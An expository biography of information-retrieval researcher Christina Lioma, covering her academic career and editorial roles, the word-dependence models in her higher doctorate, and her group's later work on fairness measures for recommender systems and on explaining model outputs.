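# Christina Lioma: career and research in information retrieval and machine learning

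## Education, academic posts and editorial roles

Christina Lioma is a professor in the Department of Computer Science (DIKU) at the University of Copenhagen. She trained in information retrieval, the study of how machines find and rank documents that answer a request. She now also works on recommender systems and language models, and on ways to check whether such systems are accurate, fair and explainable. According to her research group's page, the University of Copenhagen's *Inference & Retrieval Lab*, her current interests include how models represent data internally, flawed benchmarks, computing's energy use and the regulation of AI.

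Search engines are the best-known application of information retrieval. Suppose a traveller searches for "flights from Copenhagen to Glasgow" in an engine that holds only three one-line pages: "Flights from Copenhagen to Glasgow", "Flights from Glasgow to Copenhagen" and "A short history of Glasgow". The engine has to estimate each page's relevance, or how well it meets the need behind the request. A simple method is to treat each page as a bag of words, counting its words and ignoring their order and relations. The history page shares only one word with the request, so it correctly ranks last. The two flight pages contain the same words and get the same score, although one of them is useless to the traveller.

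In her doctoral thesis, *Part of speech N-grams for information retrieval* (2008), Lioma observed that most retrieval systems at the time relied largely on counts of single words and so implicitly assumed that words occur independently of each other. Much of her work over the following decade aimed to relax that assumption.

A recommender system does a similar job without a typed request. It picks and ranks items, such as songs or jobs, for each user, often based on what that user and others chose before. If the same traveller later opens a booking site and finds Glasgow hotels at the top of the page, a recommender system probably put them there. Search engines and recommender systems both produce ranked lists, so many of the methods for evaluating one also work for the other.

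### From Glasgow to Copenhagen

Lioma received an M.Hons from the University of Glasgow in 2001 and then an M.Sc. from the University of Manchester. Her University of Copenhagen staff profile, *Christina Lioma*, dates the M.Sc. to 2003, but her own list of her work, *Christina Lioma Publications*, dates the master's thesis to 2004. The thesis proposed a method for summarising texts automatically. By September 2004 she was back in Glasgow and was first author of the Glasgow team's paper at CLEF, a European forum where research groups test their search systems on shared data.

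Her doctoral supervisor was C.J. van Rijsbergen, the author of an early textbook on information retrieval. Her most frequent co-author in those years was Iadh Ounis. Webis' *Christina Lioma*, an online index of her papers up to 2023, lists ten that they wrote together. With Ounis as first author, they and four others published a 2006 paper on Terrier, a search platform that the Glasgow group built for experiments on large collections. The group entered Terrier in competitions at CLEF, where it handled French documents in 2004 and won first place in a web search task in 2005. At TREC, the American counterpart of CLEF, it took a second-place award in 2006.

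Alongside this engineering, Lioma and Ounis wrote several papers on using grammar to improve search. One of them, on shrinking a search engine's index by discarding less informative material, was nominated for best paper at the 2007 European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR). Lioma's doctoral thesis grew from the same idea and used sequences of word classes, such as noun and verb, as extra evidence of what a text is about.

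Sources also disagree on the date of Lioma's PhD. The University of Copenhagen gives 2007, but Glasgow's library entry for her thesis gives 2008 as the year of award, and her own publication list also gives 2008. Since Glasgow awarded the degree, 2008 is the safer date. She may well have finished the work in 2007 and received the degree the year after, which would fit with her starting a research job elsewhere in 2008, but neither university explains the difference.

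Lioma then held four short posts in three countries. The co-authors in Lioma's publication list make the sequence fairly easy to follow, although publication dates only roughly match the posts because papers often come out a year or more after the work.

In 2008 she was a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven in Belgium, where she worked with Marie-Francine Moens. One of their papers dealt with hidden text salting, in which the sender of an email inserts text that a spam filter processes but the recipient does not see. Another, with Leif Azzopardi, dealt with pseudo-relevance feedback, in which a search engine assumes its top results are relevant, adds words from them to the query and searches again.

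The next year she worked in the linguistics department at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where she taught four courses, ranging from computational linguistics to programming in Perl. She wrote several of her 2009 papers with Roi Blanco and continued to write some with Moens. One paper from that year models how hard a query will be for a search engine, using subjective logic, a calculus in which every belief carries an explicit amount of uncertainty.

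Lioma was a senior researcher at the University of Stuttgart in 2010, where she worked mainly with Hinrich Schütze on specialised collections that ordinary search handles poorly. They worked with Charles Jochim on expanding patent queries with translations of terms and phrases, and with Alok Kothari they tried to separate the different senses of a word in physics searches. Her first listed paper with the Danish information scientists Birger Larsen and Peter Ingwersen also dates from that year, before she had a job in Denmark.

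In 2011, Lioma took a postdoctoral position at the Technical University of Denmark. Radu Dragusin and Paula Petcu wrote their master's thesis there on a search engine for rare diseases, supervised by Lioma and Ole Winther. Rare diseases are hard to search for because doctors have to search by symptoms and few people write about the diseases. The project led to a conference paper the same year and then to FindZebra, a search engine that the team described in a medical informatics journal in 2013, according to the *Christina Lioma* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

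Lioma moved to DIKU in 2012 as an assistant professor on a Freja fellowship, a University of Copenhagen award for research excellence. The money let her set up her own group, according to the university's *Newly appointed professor is playing a significant role in the artificial intelligence* (2019). She became associate professor in 2014. During this period she published with her most frequent co-authors. Webis lists 24 joint entries with Jakob Grue Simonsen, a DIKU colleague, and 18 with Larsen.

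Her research topics also widened. In 2012 she, Larsen and Wei Lu studied whether rhetorical relations between parts of a text, such as contrast or explanation, help a search engine rank it. In a 2015 paper, she, Alessandro Sordoni, Yoshua Bengio and others used a neural network to suggest a user's next query from the earlier ones. In 2016 she worked with Brian Brost, Ingemar Cox and Yevgeny Seldin on comparing several ranking methods at once on live users.

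In 2018 Lioma became head of DIKU's Machine Learning section. According to the University of Copenhagen's 2019 article, her team that year came second out of 686 submissions in a Spotify competition to predict whether listeners would skip a track, and won an international contest on telling true from false statements in political speeches. By then her work had moved well beyond document search. She became a full professor on 1 July 2019, the third woman to hold that rank at DIKU.

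Lioma no longer heads the Machine Learning Section. The University of Copenhagen's *Management* and *Employees in the Machine Learning Section* pages both list Yevgeny Seldin, her co-author from 2016, as the head. She remains in the section as a professor, according to the university's staff list.

### The higher doctorate

Between the headship and the professorship, Lioma earned the degree of doctor scientiarum (dr.scient.), a Danish doctorate in the natural sciences that ranks above the PhD and has no equivalent in many countries. The dissertation is called a *disputats*. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Guide for future doctors and assessors*, the degree is the highest academic degree the university awards, and it is given for "considerable scientific insight and maturity" and a substantial contribution to the field. The university compared it to the German and French habilitation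 in its 2019 article.

A ministerial order of 1996 sets the procedure. The University of Copenhagen's *Dissertation guidelines* are still based on it, and Aarhus University's *Doctoral Degrees* includes an English text. Anyone with a master's degree or PhD in the relevant field may submit a dissertation, which may be a single work or a set of related works with an account that connects them. The university appoints two or three experts at professorial level, who normally have eight months to recommend acceptance or rejection. An academic body then votes, and even a unanimous recommendation to accept needs the support of two-thirds of all the body's voting members.

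If the dissertation passes assessment, the candidate defends it in public and may open with a lecture of up to 30 minutes. Two official opponents, usually members of the assessment committee, then get up to an hour and a half each, including the candidate's replies. Audience members who sign up may speak as unofficial opponents for up to 45 minutes each. The whole event may last no more than six hours. The official opponents then report whether they found the defence satisfactory. If both did, the university awards the degree, and the new doctor may wear a ring engraved with the head of Minerva.

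Lioma's dissertation, *Dependencies: Formalising Semantic Catenae for Information Retrieval*, presents nine models of how meanings in a text depend on each other. Her official opponents were Lee Giles of Pennsylvania State University and Gabriella Pasi of the University of Milano-Bicocca, according to *Defence of Doctoral Dissertation*, an announcement in the university newspaper Uniavisen. Simonsen, her most frequent co-author, chaired the defence, but under the order only the opponents judge it. When a dissertation includes joint work, the order also requires co-author statements describing the candidate's contribution, and readers could ask the faculty for these.

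She defended her dissertation for a higher doctorate in computer science on 7 June 2019. She was probably the second woman in Denmark to receive the degree, because the University of Copenhagen's article on her promotion describes her that way in both its opening and its biographical note. However, a later passage describes the dissertation as the first ever by a woman. In the same article, Lioma said only that she was "one of the first women" to receive the degree. The university does not name the woman who received it before her.

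### Journals and conferences

Lioma became an associate editor of *Information Processing & Management* (IPM) and the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* (JASIST) in 2016, and also of *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* (TOIS) in 2017. An associate editor typically finds reviewers for assigned submissions, weighs their reports and recommends a decision.

The editor-in-chief chooses the associate editors at both TOIS, according to *ACM TOIS, the Big Sister of ACM TORS* (2026), and JASIST, according to ASIS&T's *JASIST Editor-in-Chief Job Description*. At TOIS, the editor-in-chief also makes the final decision on what is published. TOIS now receives almost 1,000 submissions a year, far too many for one person to handle closely. Lioma's University of Copenhagen profile is good evidence of when her three editorships began. It shows no end dates for them,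 but its latest entries are from 2018, so it is weak evidence that she still holds the posts.

Conferences matter at least as much, because computer scientists publish a large share of their results there, after peer review. Lioma's largest organising job was in 2013, a year into her time at DIKU, when she was a general co-chair of the International Conference on the Theory of Information Retrieval (ICTIR), held in Copenhagen from 29 September to 2 October. General chairs are responsible for the whole event, including the venue and budget. She also edited the proceedings with Oren Kurland, Donald Metzler, Larsen and Ingwersen.

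Lioma co-chaired the tutorials at ECIR in 2016, helping to choose the teaching sessions that run alongside the research talks, and co-chaired the short papers at ICTIR in 2017. She sat on the senior program committees of the Conference on Information and Knowledge Management (CIKM) in 2016 and of SIGIR, the field's main conference, in 2017 and 2018. Senior members usually advise the program chairs and guide discussion among reviewers who disagree. The profile also lists three workshops she co-organised between 2012 and 2014, two of them on search in large scholarly collections, and several turns as a mentor to doctoral students.

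Lioma's work continued after the period the profile covers. She co-wrote the overview of the TREC 2019 Decision Track with Mustafa Abualsaud, Maria Maistro, Mark Smucker and Guido Zuccon. A TREC track is a shared task in which the organisers supply the documents and questions, teams from different institutions submit rankings, and an overview describes the task and results. Lioma was on the organising side of this track, having entered such tasks as a competitor during her Glasgow years.

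Lioma and Hideo Joho of the University of Tsukuba were program chairs of the CLEF 2020 conference, in charge of selecting the research papers. She was also one of the six editors of that year's ICTIR proceedings, Balog, Setty and colleagues' *ICTIR '20* (2020). According to the foreword to the *Proceedings of the 2020 ACM SIGIR on International Conference* (2020), the pandemic forced ICTIR's organisers to move the conference online from Stavanger, Norway. CLEF, planned for Thessaloniki, also moved online, and the two conferences took place within twelve days of each other in September.

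## Research on how words and sentences depend on each other in search

Lioma objected to the bag of words because it treats words as if they occurred independently of each other. In *Dependencies*, her dissertation for the higher doctorate, Lioma (2017) pointed out that the bag of words represents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" identically.

Researchers have used bags of words since the 1950s and criticised them for about as long. They kept the method because counting words is fast, works on very large collections, copes well with untidy text and makes it fairly easy to see why a document ranked where it did. Methods that relied on grammar needed more computation and usually ranked documents less well. Frederick Jelinek, who worked at IBM in the 1980s, supposedly said that "every time we fire a linguist, system performance goes up". Lioma wanted to keep most of the advantages of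 counting while recovering some of the meaning it loses.

### Word classes in the PhD thesis

Lioma first drew extra meaning from word classes. Software can label them with over 90% accuracy, and there are only a few of them, so a search engine can process them with little computation. In *Examining the Content Load of Part of Speech Blocks for Information Retrieval*, Lioma and Ounis (2006) hypothesised that the more often a group of word classes occurs, the more content it carries. In her thesis, Lioma analysed such sequences statistically and found that their frequency was related to how informative they were.

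Lioma and her supervisor, van Rijsbergen, explained one use of the idea in *Part of speech n-grams and Information Retrieval* (2008), an article based on their work at Glasgow. Their example is "the cat sat on the mat". A program labels the words as determiner, noun, verb, preposition, determiner and noun, then cuts the labels into short overlapping sequences. With sequences of three, the first is determiner-noun-verb ("the cat sat") and the second is noun-verb-preposition ("cat sat on").

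Next, each class gets a score for how likely it is to be informative. Nouns get 1, on the assumption that they are always informative. Verbs, adjectives and participles get about 0.33, and all other classes get 0. The 0.33 follows from assuming that informative content has an overall probability of 0.5. Nouns are one of four content classes, so they contribute 0.25. The other three classes make up 0.75 of the total and must contribute the remaining 0.25, and 0.25 divided by 0.75 is about 0.33.

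The score of a sequence is the average score of its word classes, so "the cat sat" and "cat sat on" both get 0.44, "sat on the" gets 0.11, and "on the mat" gets 0.33. A word's weight depends on the scores of all the sequences that contain it. With a plain average of those scores, "cat" would get 0.44 and "the" would get 0.30. "The" gets some weight from its neighbours even though determiners score 0. Two equally common words can therefore get different weights. In one collection of web pages, "dental" and "symptom" each occurred about 37,000 times, but "dental" got a weight of 0.29 and "symptom" got 0.35.

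Lioma and van Rijsbergen used the weights in a search engine by multiplying them into the scores from BM25, a standard ranking formula based on word counts. They tested the combination on WT10G, a collection of web pages, with 100 queries. Their main measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when relevant documents are nearer the top. For queries that described what the user wanted, adding the weights to default BM25 raised mean average precision from 0.175 to 0.200, a gain of 14.3%. The gain was still 12.8% after they tuned both systems.

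For queries of a few keywords, however, the gain was only 0.5%. The weights help to reduce the influence of words that add little information about the topic. Long queries contain many such words, but someone who types only a few keywords has already left them out. Lioma and van Rijsbergen acknowledged that short queries were more realistic, and that in this respect their result supported the general view that linguistics was of little use to practical search engines. Lioma nonetheless continued with the approach in *Part of Speech Based Term Weighting for Information Retrieval* (2017), written with Blanco and first presented at a conference in 2009.

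### A document as a network of words

Of the nine models of semantic dependence in *Dependencies*, three deal with words, four with sentences and two with concepts.

Model I, from Blanco and Lioma's *Graph-based term weighting for information retrieval* (2011), turns each document into a network. Every distinct word becomes a point, and a line joins two words that occur close together, for example within four words of each other. Each word starts with a weight of 1. The program then updates all the weights repeatedly, using a version of PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised to rank web pages by their links:

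S(i) = (1 − φ) + φ · Σ S(j) / L(j)

S(i) is the weight of word i. The sum covers every word j that has a line to word i, and L(j) is the number of lines that word j has. The number φ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the connections matter. In effect, each word divides its weight among its neighbours. A word gets a high weight if it has many neighbours, especially if those neighbours have high weights.

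Suppose the text is "flights to Glasgow", with lines only between adjacent words and φ at 0.85, a common choice. "To" has two neighbours and gets a weight of 1.46, while "flights" and "Glasgow" get 0.77 each. A search engine should not treat "to" as the key word, so Blanco and Lioma combined the weights with inverse document frequency, a standard measure of how rare a word is across the whole collection. They also built a version of the network that uses grammar. In "speeding cars", an arrow carries weight from "speeding" to "cars" because the first word modifies the second.

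The network also changes how the system handles document length. A long document repeats words more often than a short one, so ranking by raw counts places it higher even if it is no more relevant. BM25 has an adjustable correction for this. In the example above, the three network weights average 1 per word, and the average stays at 1 for a text of any length as long as every word has a neighbour. Blanco and Lioma therefore argued that the weights need no separate correction. But a long document can still contain better-connected words than a short one, so the argument needed testing.

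Blanco and Lioma ran 350 queries on three collections and found that the network weights performed about as well as a carefully tuned BM25. When they added measures of the network's overall shape, such as the typical number of steps between two words, their system sometimes did better than BM25. In the dissertation, Lioma wrote that Model I makes length correction obsolete. The experiments support dropping it from this type of system, but the main benefit was a simpler formula, and the rankings improved only in some cases.

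### "Red tape" and "scarlet tape"

Search engines that look for dependent words usually count how often the words occur together. In *Non-Compositional Term Dependence for Information Retrieval* (2015), Lioma, Simonsen, Larsen and Niels Dalum Hansen argued that this can be misleading. "Tape measure" may well be more common than "red tape", but the words in "red tape" depend on each other more. Together they mean bureaucracy, which nobody could work out from "red" and "tape" separately. Linguists call such phrases non-compositional.

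Model II detects them by swapping words, an idea that the team took from the computational linguists Kiela and Clark. If "tax office" becomes "tax bureau", the meaning hardly changes. If "red tape" becomes "scarlet tape", the bureaucracy disappears. To measure the change, the program collects the words that occur around each version and turns the counts into probabilities. It then calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

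D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w))

P(w) is the probability of finding the word w around the original phrase, and Q(w) is its probability around the altered one. The sum covers all the surrounding words. In this invented example there are only three of them, and the logarithm is the natural one:

| Surrounding word | P: "red tape" | Q: "scarlet tape" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| permit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
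| cut | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| ribbon | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.22 |

The divergence is 0.44. "Tax office" and "tax bureau" would appear in mostly the same contexts. If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for one and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the other, the divergence would be only 0.03. The program swaps each word of the phrase in turn, so it would also try something like "red ribbon". A high overall score suggests that the phrase is non-compositional.

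The real system is cruder than the example because it collects the five words on either side of "red" and of "tape" separately and then combines the results, even though most sentences containing "red" have nothing to do with bureaucracy. It also adjusts the counts so that no word has a probability of zero, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

Based on the scores, the team treated the least compositional queries as fixed phrases and the rest as bags of words. They tested this with 150 queries on about 556,000 documents, mostly news and government text, and with 200 queries on 50 million web pages. For comparison, they ran systems that treated every query as a bag of words or every query as a phrase.

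Choosing query by query worked slightly better than either. On the web pages, 43.6% of the top ten results were relevant, compared with 41.8% for the strongest comparison system. Gains were larger for queries of two to four words, averaging around 8% on the same measure. Queries such as "french lick resort casino" benefited most, because the words name one particular place. "TV show" did badly, because a page about a television programme can be relevant without containing that phrase.

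The 43.6% figure comes from a version of Kiela and Clark's original technique, not from the Kullback-Leibler method. The original technique represents the surroundings as vectors, or lists of numbers, and compares their directions. The team tested several versions of it, which produced five of the six best scores across the two collections and three measures. The best Kullback-Leibler version reached 43.2% on the same test, also beating the comparison systems, but the benefit came mainly from choosing which queries to treat as phrases.

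It is also unclear how well Model II recognises non-compositional phrases. In her dissertation, Lioma described the divergence as an accurate approximation of how strongly words depend on each other. The team was more cautious in the 2015 paper, warning that better search results were not evidence of accurate detection. In *A Study of Metrics of Distance and Correlation Between Ranked Lists*, Lioma and Hansen (2017) confirmed that nobody had yet evaluated the method's accuracy.

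### The other seven models

Lioma and Hansen tested detection directly with Model III. It makes the same word swaps but represents each phrase by a ranked list of up to 1,000 numbers that indicate how informative the surrounding words are. The researchers used seven standard measures to compare the lists and checked the results against human judgements of 1,048 two-word phrases. With all seven, Model III beat the published scores of earlier systems, including a 2015 deep-learning system that, unlike Model III, needed training on labelled examples.

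The result is a little puzzling because the lists keep the numbers but not the words they belong to, so two phrases used in completely different contexts could in principle have similar lists. Lioma and Hansen also acknowledged that all word-swapping methods confuse non-compositional phrases with merely conventional ones, whose words are also hard to replace.

Models IV to VII deal with sentences rather than words. Model IV comes from her 2012 work on rhetorical relations, such as the contrast set up by a sentence that begins "Although it started out as a research project". The model estimates how likely text in each kind of relation is to be relevant and includes that estimate in the ranking.

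The other three sentence models measure coherence, or how well a text hangs together. They track the people, organisations and things that a text mentions from one sentence to the next. In a report on the Microsoft antitrust trial, "Microsoft" might be the subject of one sentence and the object of the next. Model V measures how disorderly these patterns are. Models VI and VII build a network that links sentences to the things they mention, and use its structure to measure coherence. Lioma and her co-authors tested the three models in search and on a standard coherence task that involves the order of sentences in a text. According to Lioma, Model VII had the highest accuracy reported at the time on the coherence task.

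The last two models use subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain beliefs. Model VIII is her 2009 model of query difficulty. Model IX deals with Ingwersen's principle of polyrepresentation, which holds that search can improve by combining several descriptions of the same document or information need. Subjective logic has separate rules for independent and dependent descriptions, so the system does not have to treat related descriptions as unrelated.

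### Simple models and neural networks

In the first chapter of the dissertation, Lioma criticised her field for putting most of its effort into training existing methods on ever larger and harder data, which she said was making the methods harder to interpret. She considered this work useful but thought it should not be the only approach, and warned that it could bring the field to a standstill. She also complained that researchers kept applying a few basic questions to new tasks. She found it "alarming to see how little reasoning is done outside word counts" after more than 50 years of work in the field. She added that several of her own advances could have come 20 years earlier if anyone had asked the questions behind them.

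She recommended an approach between counting words and attempting a full analysis of language. She said researchers should borrow more from mathematics and other disciplines, use simple models that people can understand, and ask new questions, such as how a search engine could help people judge whether a document is credible or biased.

Her warning of a standstill has turned out to be wrong. Neural language models, which learn to represent and predict text from huge collections, are now used for most text processing. They have grown to billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, and have kept improving. Because they use word order and context, they can easily identify who loves whom in the John and Mary example. A single model can also handle idioms, contrasts and coherence, for which Lioma needed separate models. Model III outperformed a deep-learning system in 2017, which was a fair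 result for its time but is weak evidence about the much larger networks that followed.

She has a better case on interpretability. If Model II treats "red tape" as a fixed phrase, anyone can look up which surrounding words raised the score, as in the table above. Nobody can trace a large neural network's decision so directly. Simple models also need little computing power and no labelled training data. These are good reasons to use one for a narrow task where someone may have to check the decision, but weaker reasons in general search, where most people care more about finding the right page than knowing why it came first.

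Lioma later moved beyond simple models. In 2019 she published a paper that returned to non-compositional phrases using word embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent words. Two of her papers from 2020 deal with how such networks encode word order. Later, explaining what neural models do became a separate research topic for her.

### FindZebra and query suggestion

Two of her better-known collaborations from this period fall outside the nine models. FindZebra, the search engine for rare diseases, takes a patient's symptoms as the query and looks for diseases that might explain them. By 2013 the team had grown to nine authors, including Cox and Ingwersen. That year they also published a short article, *Specialised Tools are Needed when Searching the Web for Rare Disease Diagnoses*, whose title gives their conclusion.

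The other collaboration was the 2015 query-suggestion network with Sordoni, Bengio, Hossein Vahabi, Simonsen and Jian-Yun Nie. It is an encoder-decoder, a neural network in which one part turns the user's earlier queries into numbers and another part produces text from those numbers. For example, someone who searched for "flights to Glasgow" and then "Glasgow airport" might get a suggestion about buses into the city, while someone who searched only for "Glasgow airport" might get a different one.

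The network came out in the same year as the "red tape" paper and took the opposite approach, learning from examples how words and queries follow each other. In her dissertation two years later, Lioma listed it among her papers that were unrelated or only marginally related to semantic dependence.

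## Research on fairness measures and on explanations of model output

Since about 2020, much of Lioma's research has dealt with how to check AI systems. She and her colleagues examine whether the scores researchers use to measure fairness in recommender systems mean what they appear to mean. They also study whether explanations of a model's output reflect what the model did.

Researchers other than Lioma led most of these papers. Theresia Veronika Rampisela, whose doctorate Lioma supervised with Maria Maistro and Tuukka Ruotsalo, is the first author of all the group's fairness papers discussed here. Pepa Atanasova led the main early papers on explanation, and Pietro Tropeano led a 2026 study of how shrinking a language model affects explanations of its output.

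### Exposure and the Gini index

A recommender system has a limited number of slots to fill. For example, a music service that shows ten songs to each of 1,000 users has 10,000 slots to divide among the songs in its catalogue. A song's exposure is how often and how prominently users see it. The simplest measure of exposure counts the users who have the song in their top ten. Other measures give more weight to higher positions, because people are more likely to look there. Individual item fairness is how evenly the system spreads exposure over single items rather than groups of items.

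Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, examined the measures that consider only exposure and ignore whether users want the items. One of them is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. With n items sorted from least to most exposed, it is:

G = Σ (2j − n − 1) · E(j) / (n · Σ E(j))

E(j) is the exposure of the item in position j, and both sums cover all the items. A score of 0 means that every item has the same exposure.

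If four users each get one recommendation from a catalogue of four songs, and all four get the same song, the sorted exposures are 0, 0, 0 and 4. Only the last song adds to the numerator, which is (8 − 4 − 1) × 4 = 12. The denominator is 4 × 4 = 16, so the score is 0.75. This is the least fair outcome possible, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it looks as if it could be much worse.

Rampisela and her co-authors write that the index reaches 1 when a single item fills every slot, but their formula gives 1 − 1/n in that case, which is close to 1 only in a large catalogue. The index can also miss the fair end of the scale. If a fifth user joins, the most even split possible gives one song two users and the others one each, which scores 0.15.

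Their correction is to work out the best and worst scores possible for the given numbers of users, items and slots, and to rescale:

corrected G = (G − best) / (worst − best)

With k slots per user, the worst score is 1 − k/n, because the system fills a user's slots with different items. In the four-song example, the best score is 0 and the worst is 0.75, so the corrected score is 1, as it should be.

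### Eight measures and their faults

The study covers eight families of measures and identifies five theoretical limitations. One limitation, which affects all eight, is that a measure cannot reach one or both ends of its scale. The other four each affect one measure: it may fail to account for how often an item appears, be impossible to calculate, give a perfect score to any recommendations, or depend on how the software represents items.

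| Measure | What it captures | A main weakness | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | How evenly items share the slots | Cannot reach 0 | Use the corrected version |
| Qualification fairness | Share of the catalogue that anyone sees | Same score whether an item appears once or 1,000 times | Use the corrected version |
| Entropy | How close exposure is to uniform | Undefined if any item never appears | Use the corrected version |
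| Gini index | Inequality of exposure | Often cannot reach 0 or 1 | Use the corrected version |
| Fraction of satisfied items | Share of items that get at least an equal share, rounded down | Always perfect if there are fewer slots than items | Use the corrected version, but only with enough slots |
| Violation of coverage disparity | Gaps in exposure between similar items | Depends on how the software represents items | Avoid |
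| Individual-user-to-individual-item disparity | Distance from random exposure, user by user | Same score for every system in a single round of recommendations | Avoid |
| All-users-to-individual-item disparity | Distance from random exposure, over all users | Scores bunch near 0 | Avoid |

The team resolved three of the five limitations. Rescaling fixes the range of most of the measures, and Jain's index replaces qualification fairness, which ignores frequency. Leaving unseen items out of the entropy sum makes entropy calculable. This is equivalent to the standard convention in information theory that zero times the logarithm of zero counts as zero, so careful programmers may already have avoided the problem.

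The corrections matter less in large catalogues. The team tested seven recommenders on six datasets, including one from the music service Last.fm with 2,823 items. For one recommender there, the correction changed the Gini score only from 0.885 to 0.884. Correction also never changed a measure's ranking of the recommenders. The original measures are usually good enough for judging which of two systems is fairer. The corrections help more for judging how fair a single system is, especially in a small catalogue such as an insurer's.

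Comparing scores from different fairness measures is risky. In an artificial test with 1,000 users and 10,000 items, the researchers gave every user the same item in one of ten slots and filled the other nine with items nobody else received. Qualification fairness was 0.9, nearly perfect, while Jain's index was close to 0. Both scores are correct, but they differ because Jain's index squares each item's exposure, so one item with 1,000 appearances outweighs 9,000 items with one each.

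The experiments also showed that two systems can be about equally useful but differ widely in fairness. On the Last.fm data, the most accurate recommender scored 0.223 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when relevant items are nearer the top. Another scored 0.219 but had a corrected Jain's index of 0.132, compared with 0.078 for the first.

### Fairness and relevance together

Recommending songs at random could give them fairly even exposure, but few people would want to use such a system, so some measures combine exposure with relevance. In *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024) tested all such measures published up to October 2023, using four recommenders on data about music, beauty products, videos and films.

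Most of the measures correlated weakly with one another, and some contradicted each other. They also responded less to changes in rank than ordinary measures of fairness or relevance did, and their scores tended to bunch at the low end of the scale. For example, a score of 0 is the fairest on inequity of amortized attention. Its scores can bunch because it averages the difference between each item's exposure and its relevance to a user over the whole catalogue.

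Suppose a service has 10,000 films and ten slots, and a user would like 20 of the films. Exposure falls in equal steps from 1 in the top slot to 0 in the tenth, so it adds up to 5. If all ten recommendations are wrong, the differences add up to 25: 20 for the films the user would have liked and 5 for the exposure given to the wrong ones. If all ten are right, the differences add up to 15. Divided by 10,000, these become 0.0025 and 0.0015. Both scores look almost perfectly fair, and they differ by only 0.001 even though one list is useless and the other is excellent.

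Rampisela and colleagues advised using the joint measures with caution. In 2025 they proposed an alternative in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*. A Pareto frontier is the set of results for which improving either fairness or relevance would reduce the other. The team's algorithm traces this frontier for a dataset by starting with the most relevant recommendations possible, using the answers in the test data, and then making exposure more even step by step. A recommender's score is its distance from a chosen point on the frontier, such as the midpoint.

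For example, if the midpoint had a relevance of 0.8 and a fairness of 0.7, a recommender that scored 0.5 and 0.3 would be 0.5 away in a straight line. In her doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) reports that the method worked with 12 pairs of existing measures in tests on six datasets. No existing measure reliably ranked recommenders in the same order as this method. The method makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to decide how much relevance to give up for fairness, and moving the chosen point can change which recommender ranks first.

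### Fairness to users

Recommender systems can also give some users much better recommendations than others. Researchers usually check for this by comparing groups, such as age groups. In *Stairway to Fairness* (2025), Rampisela, Maistro, Ruotsalo, Falk Scholer and Lioma compared fairness between groups with fairness between individuals, using the same measures for both. They tested eight recommenders on three datasets.

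Rampisela gives an example of two user groups that the team picked from the experiments. One had 11 users and an average NDCG of 0.546, and the other had 901 users and an average of 0.471. The Gini index is only 0.037 for the two averages, which makes the system look very fair, but it is 0.446 for the 912 individual users. The averages hid the fact that each group contained people with very good recommendations and people with very bad ones. The pattern held however the team grouped the users, and no group measure consistently ranked the recommenders in the same order as any individual measure.

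*Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* appeared at ECIR in 2026. Individual fairness usually means treating similar people similarly, but most existing measures don't account for how similar users are. The one measure that does compares the items in users' lists without checking whether the users found those items relevant.

The team's new measure, pairwise user unfairness, takes the difference in recommendation quality between each pair of users and gives it more weight the more alike they are. Suppose one user's recommendations score 0.9 and another's score 0.3. The pair adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to the total before averaging if their similarity is 0.9, but only 0.06 if it is 0.1. When the team varied user similarity and recommendation quality, the new measure reflected both, while none of the older ones did.

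### General advice, and an objection

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, turned these findings into five questions for anyone designing a measure of responsible AI:

- Which inputs would make the calculation impossible, for example by dividing by zero?
- What is the range of scores, and how should people interpret it?
- Which inputs produce the highest and lowest scores?
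- How much does the score change when the input changes?
- Does an existing measure already lead to the same conclusion?

They call these questions "the bare minimum", and the failures above show why designers should ask them. But a measure could pass all five and still fail to detect the most important kind of unfairness.

Suppose a job site has two vacancies, and shows the well-paid one to 50 men and the badly paid one to 50 women. Each vacancy has an exposure of 50, so the Gini index is 0, a perfect score, even though the site is discriminating against women. Measures of fairness to users might not detect this either. If the site judges relevance by past clicks, and women have mostly seen badly paid jobs, the recommendations could look equally good for both groups.

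Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, argue that fairness measures should detect discrimination and that mathematical consistency is not enough. They write mainly about systems that classify people and do not discuss Rampisela's work, but their argument applies here. Uneven exposure among songs, for example, is a problem only if it harms someone, since the songs themselves cannot be harmed.

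Rampisela points out that exposure affects an artist's royalties and a seller's income. On a recruitment site, the items may be job applicants. Measures of individual fairness have the practical advantage of not requiring data on gender or ethnicity, which companies often lack for legal or privacy reasons. If every item has equal exposure, every group of items also has equal average exposure.

That last point protects the people behind the items, but not the women on the job site. Rampisela and her co-authors give a very similar example, in which women see only lower-paying jobs, and Rampisela notes that recommendations can be equally effective for two groups and still reinforce stereotypes. The group's measures are useful for finding neglected items and badly served users, but an auditor looking for discrimination would also have to check who sees which opportunities. The 2025 guidelines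 recommend that social scientists, ethicists and policymakers help choose the measures, which is probably the best answer to the objection.

### From fact-checking to faithfulness

In her dissertation for the higher doctorate, Lioma argued for simple models that people could understand. Large neural networks are complex, so researchers try to explain their outputs afterwards. Judging by her publication list, Lioma came to this topic through fact-checking. In 2019 she was second author, after Isabelle Augenstein, of a paper presenting a dataset of real claims for testing fact-checking software. In 2020 Atanasova, Simonsen, Lioma and Augenstein published *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, on software that produces reasons for its verdicts.

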